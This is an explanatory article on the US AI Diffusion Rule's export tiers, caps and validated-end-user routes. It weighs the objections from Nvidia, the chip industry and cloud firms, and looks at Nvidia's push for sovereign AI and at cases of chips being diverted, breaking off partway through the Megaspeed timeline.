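# Why Nvidia and other US chipmakers opposed the AI Diffusion Rule and exports routed through large cloud companies

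## What did the Diffusion Rule require, and how did it favour large US cloud companies?

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", regulated US exports of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. The Commerce Department issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It exempted 18 allies from most restrictions, capped what most other countries could buy, and opened a separate route for companies vetted by the US government. The easiest version of that route suited large cloud companies, most of them American. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US industry's trade body, opposed the rule.

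### The buyers and the regulator

AI chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once. Developers train a leading AI model on tens of thousands of GPUs connected in a data centre, which few organisations can afford. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They use some of the computing power themselves and rent out the rest. Large US technology companies spent over $250 billion on capital investment in 2024, including much besides chips, according to *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank ITIF. Governments, universities and smaller cloud firms also buy AI chips, usually in far smaller quantities.

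The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. When BIS controls an item, the exporter needs either a licence for the sale or an exception that covers it. BIS began controlling AI chips in this way in October 2022, mainly with China in mind. A year later it extended the licence requirement to more countries, so a data-centre operator in the Gulf needed US permission for chips that a German operator could buy freely.

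To speed up these sales, BIS expanded its existing validated end user (VEU) scheme, which covers buyers it has vetted in advance. The scheme had applied only to China and India. In October 2024, BIS opened it to data centres in other countries where AI chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters could then ship to an approved data centre under one general authorisation instead of many individual licences, according to BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024).

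In return, operators applying under the October 2024 rule had to disclose their current and potential customers, their security plans and any ties to organisations on US sanctions lists (Federal Register, 2024). The Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy reviewed this information. The applicant's national government had to give assurances about the safe use of the technology, and approved operators had to report to BIS twice a year.

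That programme had one kind of data-centre VEU. Three months later, the Diffusion Rule split this category in two, based on where a company had its headquarters.

### Three groups of countries

The Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any destination, unless an exception applied. It also introduced the first US export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. These controls applied to the most powerful models whose weights are kept private. The rule fills 41 pages of the Federal Register (2025). The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, called its controls and exceptions arguably the most complex that BIS had ever issued.

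Twelve of the 18 allies were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), allowed companies in these places to receive chips without a licence once they had signed a certificate about how they would use them. The company's ultimate parent also had to be headquartered in the United States or one of the 18, so the German subsidiary of an Indian company could not use the exception.

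The strictest tier covered Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, a group of more than twenty that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would presume that any licence for them, or for their companies' operations elsewhere, should be denied.

The remaining countries, about 120 by the news site MeriTalk's count, fell in the middle group and were subject to caps. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) pointed out that this group included members of NATO and the European Union, as well as Israel and Singapore, alongside countries that US officials regard as evasion risks. In the US government's view, all of them had yet to adopt controls on AI chips like its own.

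### From computing power to chips

BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, because one chip can do several times the work of another. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip of the time, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 990 × 16 gives about 15,800 TPP. The two basic limits then convert as follows:

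- Small-order exception: 26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 chips
- Country cap: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

The White House used the same round numbers in its fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Those numbers apply only to chips as powerful as the H100, so a country that bought newer, faster chips would reach its cap with fewer of them.

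### Four ways to get chips into a capped country

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Used up the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Any buyer without a parent in an embargoed country | 26.9 million a year for each buyer | about 1,700 | No |
| Licence | The same | 790 million for the whole country, 2025–27 | about 50,000 | Yes |
| National VEU | Vetted companies from outside the embargoed countries | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027, for each company in each country | about 40,000, rising to about 320,000 | No |
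| Universal VEU | Vetted companies from the US and the 18 allies | No fixed amount, only shares of the company's own total | Depends on the company's size | No |

The White House expected the exception for small orders to cover the overwhelming majority of purchases, especially those by universities, hospitals and research bodies. The yearly limit applied to the buyer's ultimate parent company across all suppliers, so a company could not increase its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries or from several sellers. The exporter still needed a signed certificate from the buyer and had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s.

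A buyer who wanted more and had no VEU status needed the exporter to apply for a licence with a purchase order attached. BIS would presume in favour of approval until the country reached its cap, and then refuse. The cap was 50,000 chips over three years, shared by all licensed buyers in the country. A local cloud company planning a data centre with 20,000 H100s would have used two-fifths of it. A government could double the cap to about 100,000 chips by signing an agreement to align its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy.

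**National VEU status** was the way for a company from a capped country to build on a large scale. In an example from BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a firm's purchases stop counting against its country's cap once it becomes a National VEU. By 2027 one such firm could have had more than six times the country cap. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS set the ceilings about twelve months, or one generation, behind the computing power it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models.

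A National VEU faced heavy conditions. It needed a new authorisation for each country, and had to give BIS a list of its customers and show that its chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. BIS could add further requirements depending on the location's risks. The rule was unclear about whether the two governments also needed an agreement. One paragraph required an agreement for companies from capped countries, while another provided only that the US might seek one.

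Only companies with headquarters in the United States or the 18 allies could apply for Universal VEU status. One authorisation covered data centres everywhere outside the embargoed countries. BIS committed to deciding complete applications within 30 days "as appropriate", and the rule barred it from adding conditions beyond the published list when it granted the status. A Universal VEU holder had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new site, but did not have to hand over a customer list.

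National and Universal VEUs had to meet the same security standards. Their data centres needed certification in line with FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the US government's scheme for approving cloud services. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either round-the-clock patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Holders also had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains. To show it could meet the security standards, an applicant could offer either a credible plan or a track record of running large data centres to such standards, and the hyperscalers could cite the large data centres they already had.

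### The limits on Universal VEU holders

A Universal VEU holder faced no ceiling on the number of chips it could own. BIS limited where it could put them. The rule's text measures each limit as a share of the AI computing power that a company owns, counting its parents and subsidiaries:

- No more than 25% outside the United States and the 18 allies, which leaves at least 75% inside them.
- No more than 7% in any one capped country.
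- For American companies only, no more than 50% outside the United States.

Gibson Dunn found no precedent in US export regulations for this kind of location requirement. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, gave one reason for it. The analysis argued that cloud companies naturally build where power is cheap and financial incentives are generous, and that every new site abroad creates another opportunity for chips or their computing power to be diverted to barred buyers.

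An American company with Universal VEU status and computing power equal to one million H100s would have had to keep the equivalent of at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in capped countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them. Those 70,000 come to about 1.1 billion TPP, which is 1.4 times the country's whole cap of 790 million, but they would not have counted toward that cap. A second company of the same size could have placed another 70,000 in the same country.

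The allowance grew with the company's total number of chips. A holder needed about 714,000 H100 equivalents in total before the 7% it could place in one country matched the 50,000-chip cap, so the status was worth most to the largest firms. The White House expected the 7% share to amount to hundreds of thousands of chips, which implies companies with around three million or more in total.

National VEU status could allow a company to hold more chips in a single country than Universal VEU status. A National VEU could hold 320,000 H100 equivalents in one country by 2027, while a Universal VEU would have needed about 4.6 million in total to hold that many there. Only American companies had to keep half of their computing power in the United States. The hyperscalers still had an advantage because they could enter one country after another on a single approval, with terms they knew beforehand,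 while a local rival needed its own approval in each country or a share of the cap.

The rule let companies with validated end user (VEU) status sell computing power to customers in capped countries for running AI models. VEU holders needed permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to train the most powerful closed models for those customers.

### The government's reasons

Officials argued that as AI models improved, malicious actors could use them to develop weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. The rule's preamble, in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also described great economic and social benefits from the same models "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". Officials intended vetting to allow these benefits while preventing misuse.

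BIS was also trying to close a gap in the earlier controls. It said Chinese companies had been buying chips through "foreign subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled destinations". BIS chose the 18 allies partly because their governments had "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies".

Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would ensure that "frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". In a fact sheet, the White House described Universal VEU status as a way of "allowing responsible entities to expand rapidly and flexibly" while "keeping frontier training at home". It said National VEU status would let trusted companies serve local, governmental and regional customers while guarding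 against diversion.

The White House also stated a commercial aim, saying it was essential "that the world's AI runs on American rails". The research firm Rhodium Group likewise inferred in *Silent Saboteurs* that the rule was meant to lock other countries into relying on US AI infrastructure.

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's update to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

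## What did Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association object to, and do the objections hold up?

Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association criticized the Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, the day BIS issued it. They complained that officials had excluded industry and that the rule would make American firms lose their lead abroad. Neither mentioned cloud companies then, but the association raised them three months later in a formal filing to BIS.

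### Nvidia's statement

In Nvidia's statement, Ned Finkle, the company's vice president of government affairs, mainly objected that officials had drafted the rule in secret, that it controlled technology found in ordinary gaming PCs, that it would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security", and that it was an attempt to "rig market outcomes and stifle competition".

The complaint about secrecy is partly right. BIS held no public consultation before it issued the rule. It did not have to, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual notice and comment, as BIS noted in the rule's text. Finkle also complained that there had been no "proper legislative review", but Congress had given BIS this power in the same Act. Some people in the industry also knew about the draft. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud and software company Oracle, attacked it publicly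 on 19 December 2024 in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*. John Neuffer, the association's president, objected more carefully in the *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) to the lack of "any meaningful input from industry". BIS invited comments afterwards, but the comment period ended on 15 May 2025, the day companies had to start complying.

Finkle was right that the controls covered chips used in gaming PCs, but he was wrong about the effect, because the rule also widened an exception for those chips. BIS controlled chips by performance, starting at 4,800 TPP or at a lower figure for densely packed chips, and the best gaming cards exceed the threshold. The existing exception was for chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, and the rule extended it to all countries except the embargoed ones and their companies. Patel,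 Nishball and Xie (2025) concluded in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that gaming cards could ship freely to capped countries without notice to BIS. China had already lost access to the top cards under the October 2023 controls.

The association made a better version of this complaint in its filing, saying that the rule covered older, less advanced chips with no bearing on national security, including some used in education and agriculture. The exception for gaming cards did not apply to data-centre chips, however old. Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992 (312 × 16), just over the threshold. A university in a capped country could have bought A100s under the small-order exception, but only directly from the exporter. BIS closed that exception to sales through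 distributors because it wanted exporters to know who the final user was. The association replied that manufacturers usually know this anyway, since they have to match the equipment to the customer's power supply and network. This objection holds up because BIS created the exception to spare small buyers the licensing process, then excluded a common way of selling to them.

Finkle's claim that the rule would do nothing for security is the weakest of the four objections. Before the rule, sellers could ship advanced chips to Singapore or Malaysia without a licence. Patel and colleagues reported that middlemen were re-exporting Nvidia chips to China from such countries, and that Chinese clouds and marketplaces offered a meaningful number of H100s. They expected the rule to make this much harder, and to hurt Nvidia in the medium term by reducing Chinese access to GPUs, which conflicts with Finkle's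 claim.

Anthropic, an AI developer whose investors include Amazon and Google, "strongly supports" the rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It cited two smuggling cases, the second much weaker evidence than the first. In Singapore, prosecutors were pursuing a $390 million case over servers with Nvidia chips, which by Anthropic's account had gone to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In the other case, smugglers sent 53,000 chips worth $12 million to China through a South Korean company. Those chips averaged about $226 each, while Anthropic's own figures imply a price of around $23,500 for an H100, so they were not comparable to H100s.

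The small-order exception also left a gap for smugglers, because a buyer could order about $40 million worth of chips a year without government review. Anthropic wanted a lower limit. Patel and colleagues thought smugglers could keep buying in small batches through shell companies, as Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, had done to get other restricted equipment.

Finkle argued that the rule would rig markets but never said in whose favour. He wrote of bureaucratic control over how American companies design and sell their products, and did not mention the large cloud companies. Two days later, Patel and colleagues named Microsoft, Google and Amazon as the winners and called the rule "effectively regulatory capture" by the three.

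### The oligopoly charge

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) openly opposed the cloud route in its filing of 15 April, arguing that Universal VEU status "appears to be designed to create a global oligopoly". It said a few large cloud providers would gain market power at the expense of smaller American cloud providers and technology companies.

The complaint about smaller firms holds up, at least for Universal VEU status. An American cloud company with 20,000 H100s could have placed at most 7% of them, or 1,400, in any one capped country, fewer than the 1,700 a year that the small-order exception already allowed without vetting.

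National VEU status, which American firms could also seek, would have let such a company install far more chips, because the limit did not depend on the company's size. The firm with 20,000 H100s could have installed up to 320,000 in one capped country by 2027. Several companies could hold the status in the same country, each with its own limit. The rule therefore did not reserve large foreign data centres for the hyperscalers.

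But getting VEU status would have been expensive. Patel and colleagues counted 19 certification and policy requirements for either kind of VEU. Glueck (2025), in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, wrote that the security certification alone requires annual outside audits and "is not for the faint of heart". Oracle had been through that certification. He added that the overwhelming majority of commercial data centres did not meet the standard and had no reason to. Much of this cost is the same whether a company has one foreign data centre or fifty, and a National VEU had to apply again for every country.

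The association had a point about who could comply most easily. The word "designed" goes further than the evidence, since BIS gave security reasons for the rule and included a second route for everyone else. Patel and colleagues also expected little harm to most of the largest "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. They thought CoreWeave, Nebius and the Emirati firm G42 would keep expanding in the US and allied countries and get licences elsewhere. They considered smaller operators based in capped countries most at risk, along with developers who had planned big data centres there, as in the Malaysian state of Johor.

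### The country caps

As an example of how the caps would distort competition, the association said a single hyperscaler could use up a country's entire allowance and leave nothing for other providers. This is wrong for a hyperscaler with VEU status because, as Patel and colleagues noted, its chips would not have counted toward the cap.

The example does apply to a large company without Universal VEU status. Patel and colleagues calculated that one cluster of about 13,000 GB300s, an Nvidia chip due in late 2025, would fill a country's cap through 2027. They estimated that it would cost around $1 billion, a modest investment for a big cloud company. Oracle might have lacked the status because, according to their data, it was far over the location limits for Universal VEU holders.

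The association also predicted that companies would rush to apply for licences early and request more than they needed, partly to block their rivals. BIS had anticipated some of this: every application needed a purchase order for real goods, and licences generally lapsed after a year. But the order could be conditional on BIS granting the licence, so a well-funded company risked little by applying early.

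The association objected that India and Luxembourg would receive the same allowance, roughly one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 14 in Luxembourg. Equal caps would be an absurd way to share out computing power, but BIS meant them to keep unvetted buyers below the scale needed to train the most advanced models. A cluster large enough to train such models is equally dangerous in a small country. The rule's other routes for obtaining chips also gave large countries more room. Three Indian companies with National VEU status could together have held 960,000 H100 equivalents in India by 2027.

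**NATO members in the middle tier.** The association complained that BIS had "inexplicably" put more than twenty NATO allies, including Poland and Czechia, in the capped group. The correct number is 19, because 13 of NATO's 32 members, including the US, were in the top tier. The main objection still holds. BIS's criteria for the top tier were measures against diversion and an environment in which firms would use AI to advance shared security interests, but the rule did not explain how Poland fell short of either. The association asked BIS to return to its established country groups, which already identify low-risk destinations. CSIS reported that Poland and the Baltic states felt bitterly slighted.

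**The association objected that chips could be counted more than once.** This objection concerned a second regulation, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which BIS published a day after the Diffusion Rule appeared in the Federal Register. BIS issued it after chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC were diverted to Huawei, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. Under the new regulation, BIS presumed that most advanced silicon wafers and the unfinished chips cut from them were AI chips, whatever their actual use. A chip often passes through several countries before it is complete, and the association feared that each country would have to count it. In its hypothetical example, chips with 0.9 million TPP of computing power, equal to about 57 H100s, were counted as 2.7 million TPP.

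Most of this objection fails because the Diffusion Rule had an exception for manufacturing. It covered shipments to private companies outside the embargoed countries for developing, producing or storing chips, and under the rule's text these shipments "do not count toward country caps". The figure of 2.7 million is also a total for several countries, so it would not all have counted against one country's cap. The association was right that the exception left out repair and refurbishment, so companies might have needed separate licences for those. It also worried that a licence to replace a broken chip would use up more of the cap, but the rule's text removes failed chips from the count.

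A more serious problem was that BIS had fixed the limits in computing power through 2027, while chips were getting faster. The association said some members had nearly quadrupled the TPP of their products in two years. Patel and colleagues calculated that the small-order limit of 1,700 H100s would allow fewer than 500 GB300s. BIS partly intended this, since it wanted to restrict computing power regardless of the number of chips. But demand for computing power was also growing, and an allowance meant for ordinary commercial use in 2025 could have been very small relative to demand by 2027.

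### Cloud companies against the rule

Microsoft also objected to the rule, although hyperscalers might have been expected to defend it if it favoured them. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in February 2025, Microsoft asked the new administration to abolish the caps and to stop placing friendly countries in a second tier. It wrote that customers in countries such as Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates no longer felt sure of getting the computing power they would need.

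Microsoft had its own plans to protect, including spending $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. Patel and colleagues thought most hyperscalers would stay comfortably within the location limits, but found that Microsoft's planned investments in Malaysia would bring it right up to the limit.

Microsoft asked the government to keep the rule's security standards for data centres and its strict requirements on their operators, and to give the Commerce Department the resources to apply them. Its proposal would have removed the limits on the hyperscalers but kept the vetting that smaller firms would find harder to pass. The Semiconductor Industry Association, by contrast, objected to Universal VEU status itself.

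Oracle was more hostile. Glueck accepted controls on AI for weapons of mass destruction and on the most advanced models, but wanted BIS to regulate those uses directly and leave commercial clouds alone. He ridiculed the idea that the rule protected American hyperscalers from foreign competition: "we don't need a ride, we need government to get out of the way". Patel and colleagues thought Oracle stood to lose the most of any company, so its opposition is unsurprising. Still, given both companies' campaigns, "regulatory capture" is a poor description of how the rule came about, since Microsoft could gain ground on its competitors under the rule and still prefer no caps.

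Glueck also claimed that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80%, which is very hard to believe. According to Patel and colleagues, most existing and planned AI data-centre capacity was in the US and the 18 allied countries. They also said the rule might not reduce total chip shipments by much, because hyperscalers could take over projects abroad or build at home instead.

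In a related argument for the caps, Anthropic wrote that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build everything they wanted both in the US and overseas, and that foreign subsidies would draw data centres away from the US. If that was right, chipmakers would have lost few sales in the short run, because other buyers would have taken any chips a capped country could not buy. Patel and colleagues doubted this, citing falling H100 prices as a sign that Western demand would not make up for lost Chinese demand.

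### Would capped buyers have turned to Chinese chips?

Nvidia, the association, Microsoft and Oracle all warned that the rule would weaken America's position, and all but Nvidia specifically said that foreign or Chinese competitors would benefit. The association expected buyers to switch even to less advanced and less secure technology. Microsoft compared the situation to 5G, where Chinese equipment had spread rapidly a decade earlier. A supporter of the rule could answer that its limits would tie other countries more closely to American technology. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Lennart Heim (2025) asked whether export controls can create a global AI ecosystem led by the US.

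The association asked BIS to judge any replacement by four principles:

- It should keep the US the world leader in designing and making the chips behind AI.
- It should not encourage customers to adopt foreign alternatives.
- It should rest on accurate data, including a check on whether foreign products are comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantity.
- It should be simple to follow and enforce.

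None of these deals with diversion. The third also sets a standard that the association's own prediction must meet, and the association offered no figures on Chinese chips to help show that it does. It cited two news reports about Alibaba and Huawei expanding abroad. One dated from May 2024 and the other from eight days after the rule came out, so they are evidence of Chinese ambitions but little evidence of how buyers would react to caps.

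On quality, Anthropic compared Nvidia's and Huawei's chips in its submission:

| Chip | Year | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | Power in watts | Trillion operations a second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |

Huawei's 910C did less than a third of the work of Nvidia's GB200, and half as much per watt. It compared much better with the older H100, reaching almost four-fifths of that chip's 990 trillion operations per second. Anthropic acknowledged that Huawei's complete systems could also match or exceed Nvidia's on paper, though only by using more power. A buyer with cheap electricity might have accepted that. Software was another obstacle, and DeepSeek reportedly thought a viable Chinese alternative was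 years away.

Huawei's bigger problem in early 2025 was making enough chips. Anthropic cited an estimate that only 20% of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips were free of defects. Chinese companies had meanwhile ordered 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20s, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, for $16 billion. Chinese buyers had the strongest reasons to choose Huawei, so if they were still ordering a weaker Nvidia chip, Huawei probably had few to spare for export. CSIS likewise judged that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term because it was one to two generations behind in both performance and manufacturing. Patel and colleagues rejected outright the argument that the rule would help Huawei and China gain influence abroad.

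This is strong evidence against a quick switch in 2025 but weaker evidence against one in 2027, when the fixed caps would have been tighter in practice and Huawei would have had two more years to improve its output. CSIS was also more worried about how capped countries would adapt over time than about their immediate options.

The US government could also discourage buyers from switching to Huawei. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, it issued guidance warning that anyone dealing in certain Huawei Ascend chips might need US authorisation, because it suspected that Huawei had obtained them in breach of US export controls (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*). A data-centre operator in a capped country that chose Huawei would therefore have risked trouble with the government that controlled its access to Nvidia chips. BIS never enforced the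 caps, so they never forced a buyer to make that choice.

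## Why does Nvidia want to sell to nations and smaller operators as well as to hyperscalers?

Nvidia was urging governments to build their own AI data centres almost a year before BIS issued the Diffusion Rule. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls this sovereign AI, meaning that a nation produces AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. He presents it as good for the nations, but it also helps Nvidia, because every government or regional cloud company that buys its own chips makes Nvidia less dependent on the hyperscalers.

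### Huang's argument

In February 2024, Huang told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that every country needs to own the production of its intelligence, according to Nvidia. He said a nation's data records its culture, history and common sense, so the nation should refine that data itself. "You cannot allow that to be done by other people," he said, according to the business news site Zawya. He said that if he led a developing country, he would first turn its language and cultural data into a large language model, and that the infrastructure was "not that costly".

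At Davos in January 2026, Jensen Huang compared AI to electricity and roads and called language and culture a country's natural resource, according to Lokmat Times' *Jensen Huang on AI*. He also told Europeans that their manufacturing strength gave them a rare opportunity in robotics, according to Nvidia's *'Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History'*.

By October 2026 Huang was touring Europe with money to invest. McHugh (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* that Nvidia had put $10 billion into European startups and partners in a year. In Berlin Huang presented a ready-made data centre in a container-like box, which he said would cut setup time from months to days. Nvidia also offered governments a package of its chips and openly released models, as Basu (2026) reported in *Nvidia's CEO wants every country to build its own AI*.

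Huang also argues to Washington that the United States keeps its influence if other countries build on American technology. On a call with investors in May 2025, he said the AI race was about "which stack the world runs on", meaning the chips and the software built for them. This argument is hard to reconcile with what he tells governments abroad, because a country that wants independence gains nothing from the technology being American, and an official in Washington who wants influence has reason to keep the buyer dependent.

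### Does a nation need to own the chips?

The best reason for a country not to rely on a hyperscaler is control over its data. An American cloud company can keep the data inside the country by building a data centre there, but the company still answers to American courts. A Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach US authorities without France's consent. That is a serious problem for tax, health or defence records. An operator under local control would solve it, but that operator could lease its chips rather than buy them.

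Language and culture are a much weaker reason for a country to own chips. Training a model takes months, so a developer can rent chips for that time, keep the weights and run them elsewhere afterwards. India, which the Diffusion Rule would have capped, has organised its national project in roughly this way. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the Indian cabinet approved in March 2024, private companies such as the data-centre operator Yotta own the chips, and the government subsidises the rent that startups and researchers pay. By late 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 chips from several makers. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup, to build a large language model fluent in Indian languages, and allotted it 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months.

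Sarvam could have trained the same model on chips rented from an American hyperscaler, but India gained a domestic supplier, lower prices for its researchers and some protection against a foreign company withdrawing the service. The Diffusion Rule would have made a new project like this harder to supply, though it would not have banned it. An order for 4,096 H100s is more than twice the yearly small-order limit and about 8% of India's cap through 2027. If all 38,000 chips had been new H100s, they would have used three-quarters of that cap. A company like Yotta could have avoided the cap by becoming a National VEU, which involved vetting and customer lists.

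The benefits to domestic industry depend only partly on local ownership. A local owner keeps the profits from renting out computing power, and its staff learn to run large systems. But a hyperscaler building in the same country also needs builders, electricians and technicians. At Davos, Huang said that the economic benefit would ultimately come from applications, which companies can build on rented chips. McHugh reported that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, against 75% in the United States. That is a good reason to build more data centres in Europe, whoever owns them.

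American influence abroad does not require foreign ownership of data centres. A Microsoft data centre in Warsaw uses American technology and is managed by an American company, and a Google data centre is equally American whether it uses Google's own chips or Nvidia's. Huang's argument to Washington therefore supports exports in general, but gives no reason to prefer sales to nations over sales through hyperscalers.

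### Where Nvidia's revenue comes from

Nvidia divides its data-centre customers into hyperscalers, including Meta, and a second group it calls "AI clouds, industry and enterprise". It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026. Of this, $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from the second group, whose revenue was up 195% from a year earlier. The October 2025 figures below are calculated from Nvidia's growth rates, and the July 2026 figures come from Fortune (2026).

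| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers, $ billion | AI clouds, industry and enterprise, $ billion | Second group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 35 | about 16 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 49 | 40 | 45% |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 44% |

Customers other than hyperscalers accounted for more than half of the year's growth. In August 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that these customers would eventually make up roughly half of the data-centre business, which Fortune described as her answer to fears of an AI bubble. Their share fell slightly in the following quarter because sales to them grew by 19%, while sales to hyperscalers grew by 23%.

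Few of these other customers are nations. Kress has said the group includes sovereign buyers, regional cloud companies, businesses and data centres cut off from the internet. Nvidia put its sovereign AI revenue at just over $30 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026, more than triple the year before but only about 15% of its $194 billion data-centre revenue. Kress named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main sources. Of these five countries, the Diffusion Rule capped only Singapore. The caps threatened sales Nvidia hoped to make in places like India and the Gulf more than the sovereign sales it was already making.

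The second group is not fully independent of the hyperscalers either. The neocloud CoreWeave earned 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft, which was renting extra capacity. When a company like that buys chips, Nvidia records a sale outside the hyperscalers, but a hyperscaler's rental payments may be funding it.

Neoclouds have also borrowed heavily. Basu reported in October 2026 that shares and bonds of CoreWeave and similar companies had plunged, and that investors were worried about Nvidia financing its own customers. Governments are attractive replacement customers because they can borrow more cheaply and may keep buying for national security even when the market falls. Some of the new European demand raises the same concern about financing, however, because Nvidia is investing in companies that need its chips.

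### Customers that are also competitors

The hyperscalers are Nvidia's largest customers, but they are designing their own AI chips to reduce their dependence on it. Google has TPUs, Amazon has Trainium and Microsoft has Maia. These chips are good enough for the most demanding buyers. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars.

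Nvidia's prices give the hyperscalers a strong incentive to design their own chips. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, so it kept about $75 of every $100 in sales after the cost of making the products. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on chips can save a great deal by designing some of its own, and can then bargain harder over the rest. A regional cloud company or a ministry needs too few chips to justify the cost of designing one, so it has to buy from Nvidia or one of the few other sellers.

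Hyperscalers design their own chips, which gives Nvidia a reason to dislike a rule that steered foreign demand towards them. If an Indian company cannot get chips for its own data centre and rents from Google instead, Google can serve it with TPUs and Nvidia may sell nothing. Nvidia did not give this reason when it attacked the Diffusion Rule, so it is an inference from the company's market position. The risk was also mostly in the future, since Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers rose by about 70% in the year to October 2026 even as they designed their own chips.

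### Independence that depends on Nvidia

Basu concluded that countries seeking independence in AI might end up more reliant than ever on one American company. A nation that buys Nvidia's systems also needs its software, its spare parts and, in a few years, its next generation of chips. Nvidia's package of chips and models would add to this dependence, although a government can run an openly released model on other hardware.

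Nvidia's sales to nations also depend on Washington. On the day Huang spoke in Dubai, Moro Hub, a subsidiary of the city's electricity and water authority, agreed to build a data centre with Nvidia. At the time, the United Arab Emirates could not import Nvidia's advanced chips without a US licence. Commerce did not lift that requirement for the Emirati government and certain companies until July 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*, and the United States still chooses the companies.

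Nvidia can reasonably reply that owning the machines protects a country from some dangers, though not all. A hyperscaler can suspend an account in minutes. If the United States stops granting licences, chips already installed keep running, and the country has several years to find another supplier before they become obsolete. The country can also decide who uses the chips and for what. These advantages are worth paying for in a hospital system or a defence ministry, but they amount to much less than the independence Huang promises.

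### Megaspeed and the risk of diversion

A more serious objection is that the chips may end up with Chinese companies. A small operator has less to lose than Microsoft if it resells them, and Nvidia may know little about its owners. US rules have also given Chinese companies a reason to work through such operators. Since November 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the data centre is elsewhere, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*. An apparently independent company in Singapore could buy them without a licence.

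Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the best-known suspect. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that it had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives the official timeline:

- **2024:** Commerce began investigating Megaspeed for possible breaches of export controls.
- **May 2025:** Investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company.
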